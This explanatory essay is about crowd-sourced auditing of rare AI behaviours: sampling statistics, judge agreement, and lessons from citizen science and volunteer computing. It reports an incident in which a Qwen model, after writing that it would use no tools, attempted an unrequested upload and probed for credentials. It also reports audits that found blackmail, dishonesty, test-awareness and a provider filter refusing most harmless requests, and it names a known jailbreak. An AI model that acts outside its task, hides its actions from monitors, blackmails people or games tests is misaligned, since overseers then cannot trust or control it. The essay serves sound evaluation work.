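### How many runs are enough

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in a fraction *p* of its runs. One run misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

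chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 runs, 100,000 runs give only a 63% chance of seeing it. To reach 95%, the auditor needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

runs needed for a 95% chance ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

By the same rule, if *n* runs turn up nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. If the rate were that high or higher, *n* runs would all miss the behaviour at most 5% of the time. More runs lower this upper limit but never bring it to zero.

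The more common odd behaviours that Chowdhury and colleagues found appear in about 1% of responses to a prompt, so catching one takes only 300 runs. Catching a behaviour that appears in 1 in 100,000 responses takes 300,000 runs. The table shows how long these runs take at 1,000 tokens each and 74 tokens per second, the maximum speed of an RTX 4090 in a single conversation with a 27-billion-parameter model.

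| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour | Time on one card | Time on 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.6 days | About 2 minutes |
| 100,000 | 63% | 16 days | About 23 minutes |
| 300,000 | 95% | 47 days | About 70 minutes |
| 460,000 | 99% | 72 days | About 1¾ hours |

A funded laboratory could also do this, and could easily afford it. The same 300,000 runs take about 1,130 card-hours, which would cost roughly $540 at November's rental price for an RTX 4090, and less with batching. For Kimi K3, they would cost about $4,500 at Moonshot's price for output. A volunteer network saves that money, but its more distinctive advantage is that a thousand people can think of more things to ask.

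The formula assumes the runs are independent. Software usually chooses each token at random from the likely ones, starting from a number called a seed. If every volunteer copies a script with the same seed, or turns the randomness off, the group may produce the same answer a thousand times and count it as a thousand runs. The organisers can prevent this by giving each volunteer a separate range of seeds.

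If a behaviour appears in about 1 in 100,000 runs and 1,000 volunteers do 300 runs each, the group can expect about three sightings, but each volunteer has only about a 0.3% chance of seeing one. Someone who doubts a sighting and repeats all 300 runs will almost certainly fail to reproduce it, even if it was real. The group also has to count the runs in which the behaviour doesn't appear, because it needs the total number of runs to calculate the rate.

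Even with a full count, a few sightings give only a rough estimate of the rate. One sighting in 300,000 runs gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 12 million. Ten sightings in a million runs narrow the interval to about 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 210,000.

### Three real cases among 300 false alarms

Nobody is going to read 300,000 transcripts, so the group needs an automatic detector, such as an AI judge. Suppose the detector catches every real case but wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. Over 300,000 runs it will raise about 300 false alarms alongside the three true ones:

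share of alarms that are real = 3 ÷ (3 + 300) ≈ 1%

A detector that is right 99.9% of the time is therefore wrong in 99 of every 100 alarms. If the group published the raw number of alarms, it would overstate the rate of the behaviour about a hundredfold.

A second check removes most of the false alarms. Another detector with the same error rate would leave an average of 0.3, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. But two AI judges with similar training or identical instructions will probably misjudge many of the same transcripts, so it is safer for a person to do the second check. Reading 303 transcripts at two minutes each takes about ten hours, so ten volunteers could finish in an evening.

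Each check also misses some real cases. If two checks each independently catch 80% of them, only 64% pass both. The group then needs 3 ÷ (0.64 × *p*) runs, or about 470,000 instead of 300,000.

Some behaviours are much easier to detect because they leave a record outside the model's text. For example, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model's commands) can log every attempt to connect to the internet. The log shows whether the model tried to connect, but a person still has to decide whether the task called for it.

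### Why similar prompts defeat pooling

How often a model shows a behaviour depends on what people ask it to do, so the *p* in the formula is an average over the prompts in the test. Suppose a behaviour never appears on 99% of tasks and appears once in 1,000 runs on the other 1%. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of finding the behaviour with 300,000 runs depends on how the group spreads them across tasks.

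| Different tasks, chosen at random | Runs per task | Chance of at least one sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 93% |
| 300,000 | 1 | 95% |

With a single task, the group either sees the behaviour about 300 times or, far more probably, never sees it. A thousand volunteers who all take their prompts from one popular benchmark have the same problem, and if they find nothing, they have limited the rate only for similar prompts. They would do better to vary the subject, the language, the system prompt and the tools the model can use. Once a prompt produces a rare behaviour, it makes sense to repeat that prompt thousands of times. Neither approach will find a backdoor if nobody types its trigger.

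### An upload that nobody asked for

In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported a behaviour about as rare as this from its tests of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in August to preview the design of its next generation of models. The model is too large for a home graphics card. The copy that Willison (2026) tried took up 72.5 GB even after heavy quantisation.

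Cohere gave the model a task from CTI-REALM, Microsoft's benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work. The model had to write a rule for detecting a common attack in which somebody downloads a script with curl, a file-transfer tool, and then runs it. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that the model instead tried to send a file to a storage site in Beijing, immediately after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

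Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from the published record. The model listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. Then it tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud service and requested the response code, which would have shown whether the upload worked. Its reasoning also referred to an earlier exchange that never happened. Cohere sees invented exchanges like this in about 1% of first responses from Qwen3.8, but could not connect them to the upload.

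The sandbox had no connection to the outside, so nothing left the machine. The upload would have revealed little anyway, because the command contained only the test string and none of the information the model had just gathered. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, points out that Cohere noticed the incident only because it could see the blocked commands. Anyone monitoring the model's reasoning instead would have read that it was about to do nothing.

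*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 across Cohere's tests. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could still have up to 100 such calls in that time. That is a fair reason to care about rare behaviours, but the estimate may be very rough because Cohere has published only one unprompted case. If that was the only one, the true rate could be more than five times higher or about forty times lower. The figure is also an average over all of Cohere's tests, so it does not show how often this particular task leads to an upload.

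When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule, but one re-run is weak evidence that uploads are rare. Even if the prompt led to an upload one time in ten, a single re-run would show no upload 90% of the time. Researchers would need about 30 re-runs without an upload to conclude that the rate for that prompt is below one in ten, and about 3,000 to conclude it is below one in 1,000.

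### What happened when Cohere started the command

To find out what triggered the behaviour, Cohere prefilled the model's answer with the start of the original output, including an unfinished command, and collected hundreds of completions.

The rates were now far higher. In 23% to 36% of completions, the model went to an internal address where cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials, although its sandbox contained none. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of those hosts was an Alibaba file service.

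These figures are compatible with a very low natural rate because an unprompted upload needs two things to happen:

rate of suspicious uploads = rate of starting such a command × share of those commands that go to a suspicious address

If a model started such a command once in 20,000 calls and chose a suspicious address 20% of those times, it would make one suspicious upload in 100,000 calls. Prefilling supplies the start of the command, so it measures only how often the model then chooses a suspicious address, not how often it would make a suspicious upload unprompted. Something that appears in 23% of prefilled completions takes about a dozen runs to catch with 95% probability, compared with 300,000 for the unprompted behaviour.

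### How other people checked the claim

Developers objected within hours, and Franzen (2026) collected several of their arguments in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*. Some thought that a model writing a detection rule might reasonably imitate the attack to see what it looked like in the logs. Franzen answers convincingly that the rule was supposed to catch a download followed by execution, but the model attempted an upload.

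Others thought the command was a leftover from training. If Alibaba had trained the model in an environment that used Alibaba's own cloud, the model might occasionally produce an address like those it had seen there. Cohere accepts that this is possible and says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Ivan Zhang, one of its founders, said Cohere's own models had developed strange behaviours in training simulators.

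Developers also asked for more evidence, and Cohere published the record of the incident on Hugging Face with a script for reproducing its prefilled results. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a review of this material by one person who was sceptical at first. The reviewer found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intentions.

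Critics also said that prefilling had steered the model towards the behaviour. They are right about the high percentages, which should not be presented as the model's normal behaviour. The objection does not apply to the original upload attempt, because Cohere says that happened without prefilling. The published script can't settle the matter because, as Cornelißen explains, it asks the model to continue a piece of text from just before the web address and executes nothing. Outsiders can use it to check which addresses the model writes, but for the original attempt they have only Cohere's record, which stops before the result of the command.

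Three days after the report, Check Point, a security company that sells products for protecting AI systems, published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The company had replayed the unfinished command 64 times. According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), the model produced 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine. In a replay from an earlier point, swapping the order in which the command mentioned two transfer tools changed how often the model then used curl to contact the network.

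The variety of addresses is evidence against a simple backdoor that always sends data to the same place, at least in this context. Check Point's replays don't measure the natural rate, because they too began after the model had started using a tool. Wes considers this the main limit of the evidence, but still advises against giving the model broad freedom to act until somebody investigates further. That seems right, since an agent that uploads files by accident can do as much damage as one that does so on purpose.

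The destination may never have worked. When Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, contacted the address, Alibaba's service replied that no such storage site existed, though it might have existed at the time of the test. Le Recul adds that someone else could claim an unused name and receive whatever models send there, so the behaviour would be unsafe even if its origin were harmless.

Le Recul reports that a separate inquiry by Vals AI, which evaluates models, found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data. The inquiry did find related behaviour in Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a home graphics card at 4 bits. Alibaba had not answered VentureBeat's request for comment when Franzen wrote, and AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) said the company was not immediately available outside business hours.

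Cohere has a commercial interest in the result. It sells competing models to businesses and governments, and its report promoted its own products and urged governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on their own computers. Others can inspect Cohere's record, so this interest is no reason to dismiss it, but it makes the lack of equivalent results for Cohere's own models and those of other developers more serious. Without those results, readers can't tell whether Qwen is unusual. A few hundred prefilled completions from each of several models would be a useful first comparison and would take little compute.

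Comparing the natural rates would take much more work, but it would suit a volunteer network. Volunteers could give each model a wide range of security and programming tasks in a sandbox without internet access and log every attempted connection. Quantized to 4 bits, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next should fit on two rented H100s. If these generated 1,000 tokens per second in total, 300,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each would take about 83 hours and cost roughly $650. Processing the input would add to both figures.

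That would still be too few calls for a fair comparison. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the group could expect about three uploads from Qwen. If a rival model produced none in the same number of calls, the difference might be luck, because if the two models had equal rates, all three uploads would come from Qwen one time in eight. With a million calls to each model, at about $2,200 per model, ten uploads from one and none from the other would be very hard to explain by chance.

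## Keeping measurements comparable across contributors

A network of volunteers can combine runs from a thousand computers only if everyone tested the same model in the same way and counted the same things. Citizen-science projects faced this problem long before AI auditors did, because volunteers differ in skill and care. These projects ask several people the same question, mix in questions with known answers, give more weight to volunteers with a good record, train newcomers, and correct for mistakes that many people share.

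### Asking several people the same question

In Galaxy Zoo, more than 100,000 volunteers sorted photographs of 893,212 galaxies by shape, casting an average of about 38 votes per galaxy (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008, *Galaxy Zoo*). The researchers counted one vote per person for each galaxy and threw out all votes from 36 users who had classified the same galaxies many times. They then selected a "clean" sample of galaxies on which at least 80% of the votes agreed.

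The clean sample matched professional astronomers' catalogues more than 90% of the time in most comparisons. The volunteers disagreed with an earlier catalogue about the direction of a spiral's arms in only ten cases, and each time the catalogue turned out to be wrong. These figures somewhat overstate the volunteers' accuracy, because the clean sample included only about a third of the galaxies and left out the ones they disagreed on among themselves.

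Snapshot Serengeti asked volunteers to name the animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. An average of 27 people labeled each image, and the project used the most common answer. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) compared the volunteers' combined answers with those of an expert panel on 3,829 images and found that the volunteers were right 97.9% of the time. A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time. A single expert was right 96.6% of the time, as experts who look through thousands of photographs make mistakes when they get tired and click on the wrong animal.

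Accuracy ranged from 100% for giraffes to 50% for aardwolves. For some very rare animals, such as civets, it stayed low even with 30 volunteers per image. This is a bad sign for audits, which mostly look for rare things. Someone who has read a thousand harmless transcripts has had little practice at recognising a harmful one, and may also be too eager to find one.

Disagreement between volunteers can show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Swanson and colleagues scored each image from 0, when everyone gave the same answer, to 1, when the votes were evenly spread. The winning answer was right 99.8% of the time when the score was below 0.5 and 85% of the time when it was above 0.5. An audit could use a similar score to decide which transcripts a specialist should read. Checking only the surprising reports would take less work, but it would miss a rare animal that volunteers had mistaken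 for a common one, or a harmful transcript that they had passed as harmless.

An accuracy figure from one project can't be assumed to apply to another, so each audit would have to measure its own accuracy. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* compared projects that all used the most popular answer, and found 97.9% accuracy for Snapshot Serengeti but 93.5% for AmazonCam Tambopata.

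### Known answers, weighting and training

Measuring accuracy takes some items whose answers the organisers already know. Galaxy Zoo used them as an entrance test, and let in people who classified more than 11 of 15 galaxies correctly. Space Warps, a search for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of other galaxies behind them, mixes known images in with the rest and doesn't mark them. *Space Warps* (2015) describes software that keeps a record of each volunteer's answers to these images and uses it to interpret their other answers. For a "yes" vote, the calculation amounts to

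new odds = old odds × (share of real lenses this person flags ÷ share of other images this person flags)

Suppose a volunteer flags 90% of real lenses and 10% of everything else. Each "yes" from that volunteer multiplies the odds that the image shows a lens by nine. According to *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (2026), Space Warps gives every image a starting probability of 1 in 2,000. Five such volunteers who all say "yes" raise it to about 97%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. A volunteer who flags half of the real lenses and half of everything else is equally likely to say "yes" either way, so their votes don't change the probability.

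Weighting contributors' answers by skill can improve accuracy considerably. *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016), a review of methods from many environmental projects, reports that weighting raised Snapshot Serengeti's accuracy from 96.4% to 98.6%, which removes more than half of the errors. But projects without known answers to check against usually measure skill by how often a person agrees with everyone else. Lintott and colleagues warn that this favours the majority, and that people can agree on a wrong answer.

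That warning matters more for auditing models than for classifying galaxies. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 people spend three weeks looking for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, a downloadable model that makes images from text. In earlier sessions with 11 users, the researchers saw that they often found problems by thinking about places they had lived or jobs they knew. A scheme that rewards agreement would give less weight to the one person who recognised a slur or a stereotype that everyone else missed.

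Changing the questions can sometimes remove the need to weight contributors' votes. In earlier rounds of Galaxy Zoo, a few volunteers rushed through hundreds of images by calling them stars or artefacts, which took them straight to the next image. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), which covers a later round with more distant galaxies, reports that this stopped once that answer led to another question. Weighting would have affected only 0.8% of logged-in volunteers, so the researchers counted all votes equally.

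Practice also seems to help. Kosmala and colleagues report that newcomers to Snapshot Serengeti were right 78.5% of the time on average, while most people who had classified hundreds of images were right more than 90% of the time. Some of this difference may be because people who find the task hard give up. Overall, Kosmala and colleagues conclude that volunteers can match professionals if the project is well designed. Two of the reviewers, including Kosmala, had worked on Snapshot Serengeti, but they also give examples of professionals doing badly. In Alaska, for instance, experienced observers flying in ideal conditions saw only 68% of the moose known to be there.

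Known answers can also be unreliable. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science*, asked 769 volunteers to grade candidate gravitational lenses as definite, probable, possible or not lenses. The researchers treated the consensus of about 50 specialists as correct, although the specialists often disagreed. One specialist's grade was worth only 1.9 volunteers' grades. Astronomers will eventually be able to check many of these lenses by measuring distances, but no such measurement will settle whether a paragraph about a virus would help an attacker.

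Model organisms can give firmer answers about hidden behaviours, because somebody planted the flaw and knows what it is. Organisers could mix transcripts from such models with the real ones and count how many the volunteers catch. *ECLIPSE B* describes a similar check, in which astronomers added simulated lenses to the search, along with some random images that had bypassed the usual filters. They estimated that the whole search had found 78% of the definite lenses, but only 42% of the definite and probable ones together. Without an estimate of this kind, readers of an audit cannot tell how much it missed.

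### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose five people judge whether a transcript shows a certain behaviour, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 94%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three people are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. The same sum shows why voting fails on very hard cases. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure further.

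Real judges also tend to get the same items wrong. Snapshot Serengeti's results show how much this lowers the accuracy of majority votes. The last column gives the accuracy a simple majority would have if every volunteer were right 85% of the time and all mistakes were independent.

| Volunteers per image | Measured accuracy | Accuracy with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 85% | 85% |
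| 5 | About 90% | 97% |
| 10 | About 95% | 99.4% |
| 20 | About 98% | More than 99.9% |

A blurred photograph is hard for everyone, so the second and third opinions add less than they seem to. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The formula follows from the variance of the random error in the judges' average, which is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times as large as it would be with independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent judges. A hundred count as just under two, and at this correlation the total cannot exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*, which is two, however many judges are added.

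The effect on a majority vote is similar. If the five judges, each right 80% of the time, all give the same verdict on half of the transcripts and judge the other half independently, the correlation is 0.5. The majority is then right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 94% = 87% of the time.

Galaxy Zoo had a shared error that 39 votes per galaxy didn't remove. Volunteers found 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones, a difference far too large to be chance. If it were real, the universe would have a preferred direction. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, tested this by showing volunteers mirror images of some of the galaxies. The excess stayed anticlockwise when a real one would have become clockwise, so the cause lay in the volunteers or the website. Among galaxies that passed the 80% test in both orientations, there were 739 of each kind. *On the nature and correction of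 the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding* (2016) also attributes the excess to people.

The mirror test could have fixed this, but weighting could not, because nearly everybody leaned the same way and so agreed with everybody else. Audits can use a similar test when a judge compares two answers, by swapping the order of the answers and checking whether the verdict changes.

### When everyone uses the same AI judge

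If a thousand volunteers use their own computers and write their own prompts but send every transcript to the same AI judge with the same instructions, they count as roughly one judge for the judging step. If that judge misses a quarter of the cases, the pooled rate will be a quarter too low, and the large sample will make the margin of error misleadingly narrow.

The volunteers can correct for this if people label a sample of the transcripts by hand:

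true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other transcripts that it flags. If a judge with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 22% of the transcripts, the true rate is about (0.22 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 20%. To measure the false-alarm rate, the hand-labelled sample must include plenty of transcripts where the behaviour is absent.

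Volunteers who use several different AI judges can estimate the correlation between their errors by counting how often two judges miss the same case.

### One person's audit of Kimi K3

Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3, published under the name Anzen Research, shows how much a result can depend on how someone runs a model. UK AISI and CAISI had tested the model's hacking ability, so Agarwal mostly tested its behavior: whether it would blackmail someone, tell the truth under pressure, refuse harmful requests or try to persuade people of harmful ideas.

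Agarwal ran Kimi K3 in two configurations. The first used Moonshot's service, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active. The second used the official weights on servers run by Together, a hosting company, with reasoning off and no filter. Three other models served as controls in the same period, each with its provider's default settings. All the tests used single messages without tools.

For the blackmail test, Agarwal ran an invented scenario 100 times in each configuration. The honesty test, MASK, has 1,000 items that give the model a reason to say something untrue.

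| Model | Blackmail rate | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, first configuration | 4% | 0.94 |
| Kimi K3, second configuration | 22–26% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 0.43 |

Kimi K3 looks like the most honest of the four models in the first configuration but ranks third in the second. On blackmail, it ranks above GPT-4o in one configuration and below it in the other. Persuasion changed even more. In the category about undermining control, it tried to persuade the user 7% of the time in the first configuration and 95% in the second.

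Chance does not explain the gap in blackmail rates between the two configurations. The 95% confidence interval is 1% to 10% for the first and about 14% to 31% for the second, using the lower of the second's two figures. Those figures, 22% and 26%, come from scoring the same 100 runs in two ways, so the choice of scorer alone moved the result by four percentage points.

#### Three changes at once

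The host, the reasoning setting and the filter all changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. Reasoning might have made the model more careful. The filter might have blocked some bad answers before Agarwal saw them. The hosts might also have used different software or default settings, since Agarwal left the sampling settings to each provider.

Agarwal discloses the filter and the reasoning setting, and says that both could have hidden bad behaviour in the first configuration. But the audit's discussion attributes the changes in honesty and blackmail to reasoning, which the design can't support. A third configuration, on Together's servers with reasoning on, could have been compared with the second to isolate the effect of reasoning, and with the first to show the combined effect of the host and the filter. A hundred more blackmail runs of 2,000 tokens each would cost about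 $3 at Moonshot's output price.

The evidence about the filter is stronger for refusals. In the first configuration, Kimi K3 appeared to refuse 70% of harmless requests, and most of the harmless requests got an empty reply. In the second, it appeared to refuse 4%. Agarwal reasonably concludes that the 70% rate reflects Moonshot's service rather than the model. But an empty reply can also come from a server error or from a model that uses up its token limit while reasoning, so checking why each one stopped would be worthwhile.

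Blocked answers can badly distort a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a control model, scored 26.4% on the biology questions in WMDP, barely better than guessing, because its provider had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. It scored 65.1% on the rest.

Some conclusions hold despite the confounding. People who use Kimi K3 through these two services, with these settings, can get very different behaviour, so a blackmail or honesty score for the model is nearly meaningless unless it is reported with the configuration. The results from the second configuration also show that the released weights can produce blackmail in this scenario without any fine-tuning. The zero results in the information-leaking and murder scenarios are weaker evidence, because 100 runs without a case are still consistent with a true rate of about 3%.

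None of these rates predicts what the model would do in a real office. Kimi K3 usually recognised the blackmail scenario as a test, and often identified which one. Of 100 transcripts that Agarwal read, 42 quoted the test's name, "agentic misalignment", and 53 mentioned Anthropic. A model that recognises a well-known experiment may behave better than usual, or may play along with the story. If volunteers all used this public scenario, their results would all have this problem.

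#### How well the judges agreed

Agarwal used two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to decide whether Kimi K3 had said that it was being tested. To check the judges, Agarwal read 100 transcripts without seeing their verdicts and found that Kimi K3 had said so in all 100. GPT-5.4 detected this in 93 transcripts and Claude in 73. Two volunteers who used different judges on the same transcripts would therefore have reported rates 20 percentage points apart.

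Agarwal says the misses occurred because the judges received only 6,000 characters of each transcript. If both judges received the same text, that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 found the statement in at least 20 transcripts where Claude did not.

The audit reports a consensus figure of 69, presumably the number of transcripts in which both judges found a statement. If so, both judges missed the statement in three transcripts, when about two would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.1, which makes the two judges equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges. Three shared misses are too few for a reliable estimate, but a volunteer project with thousands of hand-labelled transcripts could produce one.

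A more serious gap is that all 100 transcripts were positive. A judge that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%, so the check reveals nothing about false alarms. It also defeats the usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

When the human reader says "yes" every time, a judge that says "yes" 93% of the time agrees with the reader 93% of the time, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. To account for this, Agarwal reported an adjusted figure that assumes chance agreement of 50%, which gives 0.86 for GPT-5.4 and 0.46 for Claude. The adjusted figure looks more sensible but doesn't make up for the lack of negative cases. Only one person labeled the transcripts, and because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both a judge and a control, it may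 have graded some of its own answers.

#### Does the audit agree with itself?

Much of the arithmetic is correct. Claude answered 65.1% of the 516 unblocked biology questions correctly, which is 26.4% of all 1,273. Kimi K3's interval on the same test, 87.1% to 90.6%, is the right width for 1,273 questions.

Other details conflict. The appendix describes the blackmail range of 22% to 26% as the spread between the two configurations, but the main text gives 4% for the first and uses that range for the second. The appendix also lists a refusal figure of 44.2% that matches nothing in the results. Agarwal says in the summary that all logs are public, but says in the methods section that Kimi K3's answers to the individual biology and cybersecurity questions are missing from the public files, so outsiders can't recheck its knowledge scores question by question. These look like the slips of one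 person working fast, and they don't overturn the main finding.

Audits are also hard to compare when the same label covers different tests. In Agarwal's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's refusals, better than any other model. But The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research got past the same model's refusals with "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old jailbreak. Both results may be correct, since a model can resist one set of prompts and fail to resist another, but they would seem contradictory to a reader who saw only the words "jailbreak test".

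### The minimum record

Kosmala and colleagues recommend that volunteers record anything that might affect a measurement, such as the weather or their equipment settings. For an audit of an open-weight model, each contributor would need to supply at least the following.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version and a checksum of the files; for a hosted copy, the host, the date and the model name it returned |
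| Settings | Precision, serving software, reasoning setting, sampling settings, seed, token limit and any known filter |
| Prompts | The full text, including the system prompt, earlier turns and any tools |
| Judge | The exact model, its instructions, how much of each transcript it read, and its hit and false-alarm rates |
| Raw logs | Every answer, with the reason it stopped, including empty replies and failed runs |
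| Uncertainty | The number of different prompts, the runs of each, and a confidence interval |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Two contributors with the same checksum have the same weights, so comparing checksums reveals whether one of them is using a quantised copy. Contributors can't compute a checksum for a model that runs on someone else's servers. Agarwal logged the model name that each service returned, which is the best available substitute but depends on the host reporting the name honestly and carefully.

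Failed runs belong in the record because leaving them out can change the measured rate. Agarwal's honesty runs produced 104 errors when the testing software crashed. If crashes are more common on long answers, and long answers are more often dishonest, dropping the failed runs would make a model look more honest than it is.

Answers to individual questions are more useful than totals. They let other people rescore everything with a better judge, and they make it possible to compare contributors who used different questions. Agarwal did this for the three control models with a Rasch model, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question:

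chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one point higher. Accounting for difficulty this way means that a contributor who happened to get the hard questions would no longer seem to have tested a weaker model. Agarwal acknowledges that three models are too few to estimate the difficulties well, and Kimi K3 had to be left out because of the missing logs. A volunteer network that tested dozens of models could estimate the difficulties much better.

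The formula for the effective number of judges also works for repeated runs, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If a contributor runs 100 prompts ten times each, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 180, independent answers. The confidence interval should be more than twice as wide as one that treats all 1,000 answers as independent.

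## Checking that a reported result is real

A full record of prompts, settings and logs lets other people check a contributor's result, but a network with thousands of contributors can't repeat every experiment. Volunteer computing projects have accepted results from strangers' machines since the 1990s, and their methods for detecting faulty and falsified results are a good starting point.

### Running the same job twice

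Wrong results come from overheated or overclocked machines, software bugs and volunteers who fake work to earn credit, according to *SETI@home* (2025). *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) measured how often errors occurred on about 600 volunteers' computers. On average, 0.2% of a machine's results were corrupt, but about 35% of the machines returned at least one corrupt result in three months. Banning every machine that made an error would have reduced the project's output by about 40%. The worst tenth of those machines made 70% of the errors, and banning only that tenth would have reduced output by less than 5%. The researchers could detect only badly formatted files and impossible values, so the true error rate may have been higher.

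BOINC, the software behind SETI@home and most similar projects, catches errors by duplicating work. As Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, explains, the server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to a third computer, and continues until enough results match (a quorum) or it reaches a limit. If each machine gets 0.2% of jobs wrong and their mistakes are unrelated,

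chance that both are wrong = 0.002 × 0.002 = 4 in a million

For an error to go unnoticed, both machines would also have to produce the same wrong answer. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars and gravitational waves, required three matching results in its first year and two after that, always from different volunteers (*The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013)). In an earlier search with 6.7 million jobs, the project's scientists thought it highly improbable that even one wrong result had passed (*The Einstein@Home search for periodic gravitational waves in LIGO S4 data* (2008)).

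Duplication works badly when the answer is predictable. Almost none of the numbers GIMPS tests are prime, so if the project compared only yes-or-no answers, a cheat could report "not prime" without doing the calculation and nearly always match an honest volunteer. Anderson's remedy is to make the program return extra output that depends on the calculation. In GIMPS's older test, for example, volunteers also send the last 64 bits of the final value, and a double-check counts only if those match. Audits that compare only yes-or-no answers have the same weakness. If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 runs, a volunteer who reports "nothing found" without running the model will agree with almost everyone. Contributors therefore need to return complete transcripts, and organisers need a way to recognise invented ones.

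### Checking trusted machines less often

Running every job twice halves a project's computing power, so BOINC uses adaptive replication to reduce the loss. The server counts how many results in a row each computer has got right, separately for each version of the program, because a computer with a working processor may have a faulty graphics card. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as its record gets longer. In SETI@home, a computer that failed a check lost its trusted status until it had returned several more valid results. Anderson reports that adaptive replication cuts the total work from twice the minimum to nearly the minimum.

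MilkyWay@home, which models the stars around our galaxy, always rechecks results that would change its current set of best solutions, and rechecks at least 10% of trusted users' other results (*Fitting the density substructure of the stellar halo with MilkyWay@home* (2018)). An audit could likewise check every alarming transcript and one in ten of the rest. Someone who faked everything would then have only a 1% chance of getting 44 harmless-looking transcripts past the checks (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.01), but someone who faked one in a hundred would have an even chance of submitting about 700 without being caught. Kondo and colleagues point out that a banned volunteer can also register again under a new name.

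### A proof instead of a second run

GIMPS can avoid most of the second run. Its main test repeatedly squares a small number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the number under test after each squaring. For numbers of the size GIMPS now tests, this takes more than 100 million squarings, and one hardware error can ruin the result.

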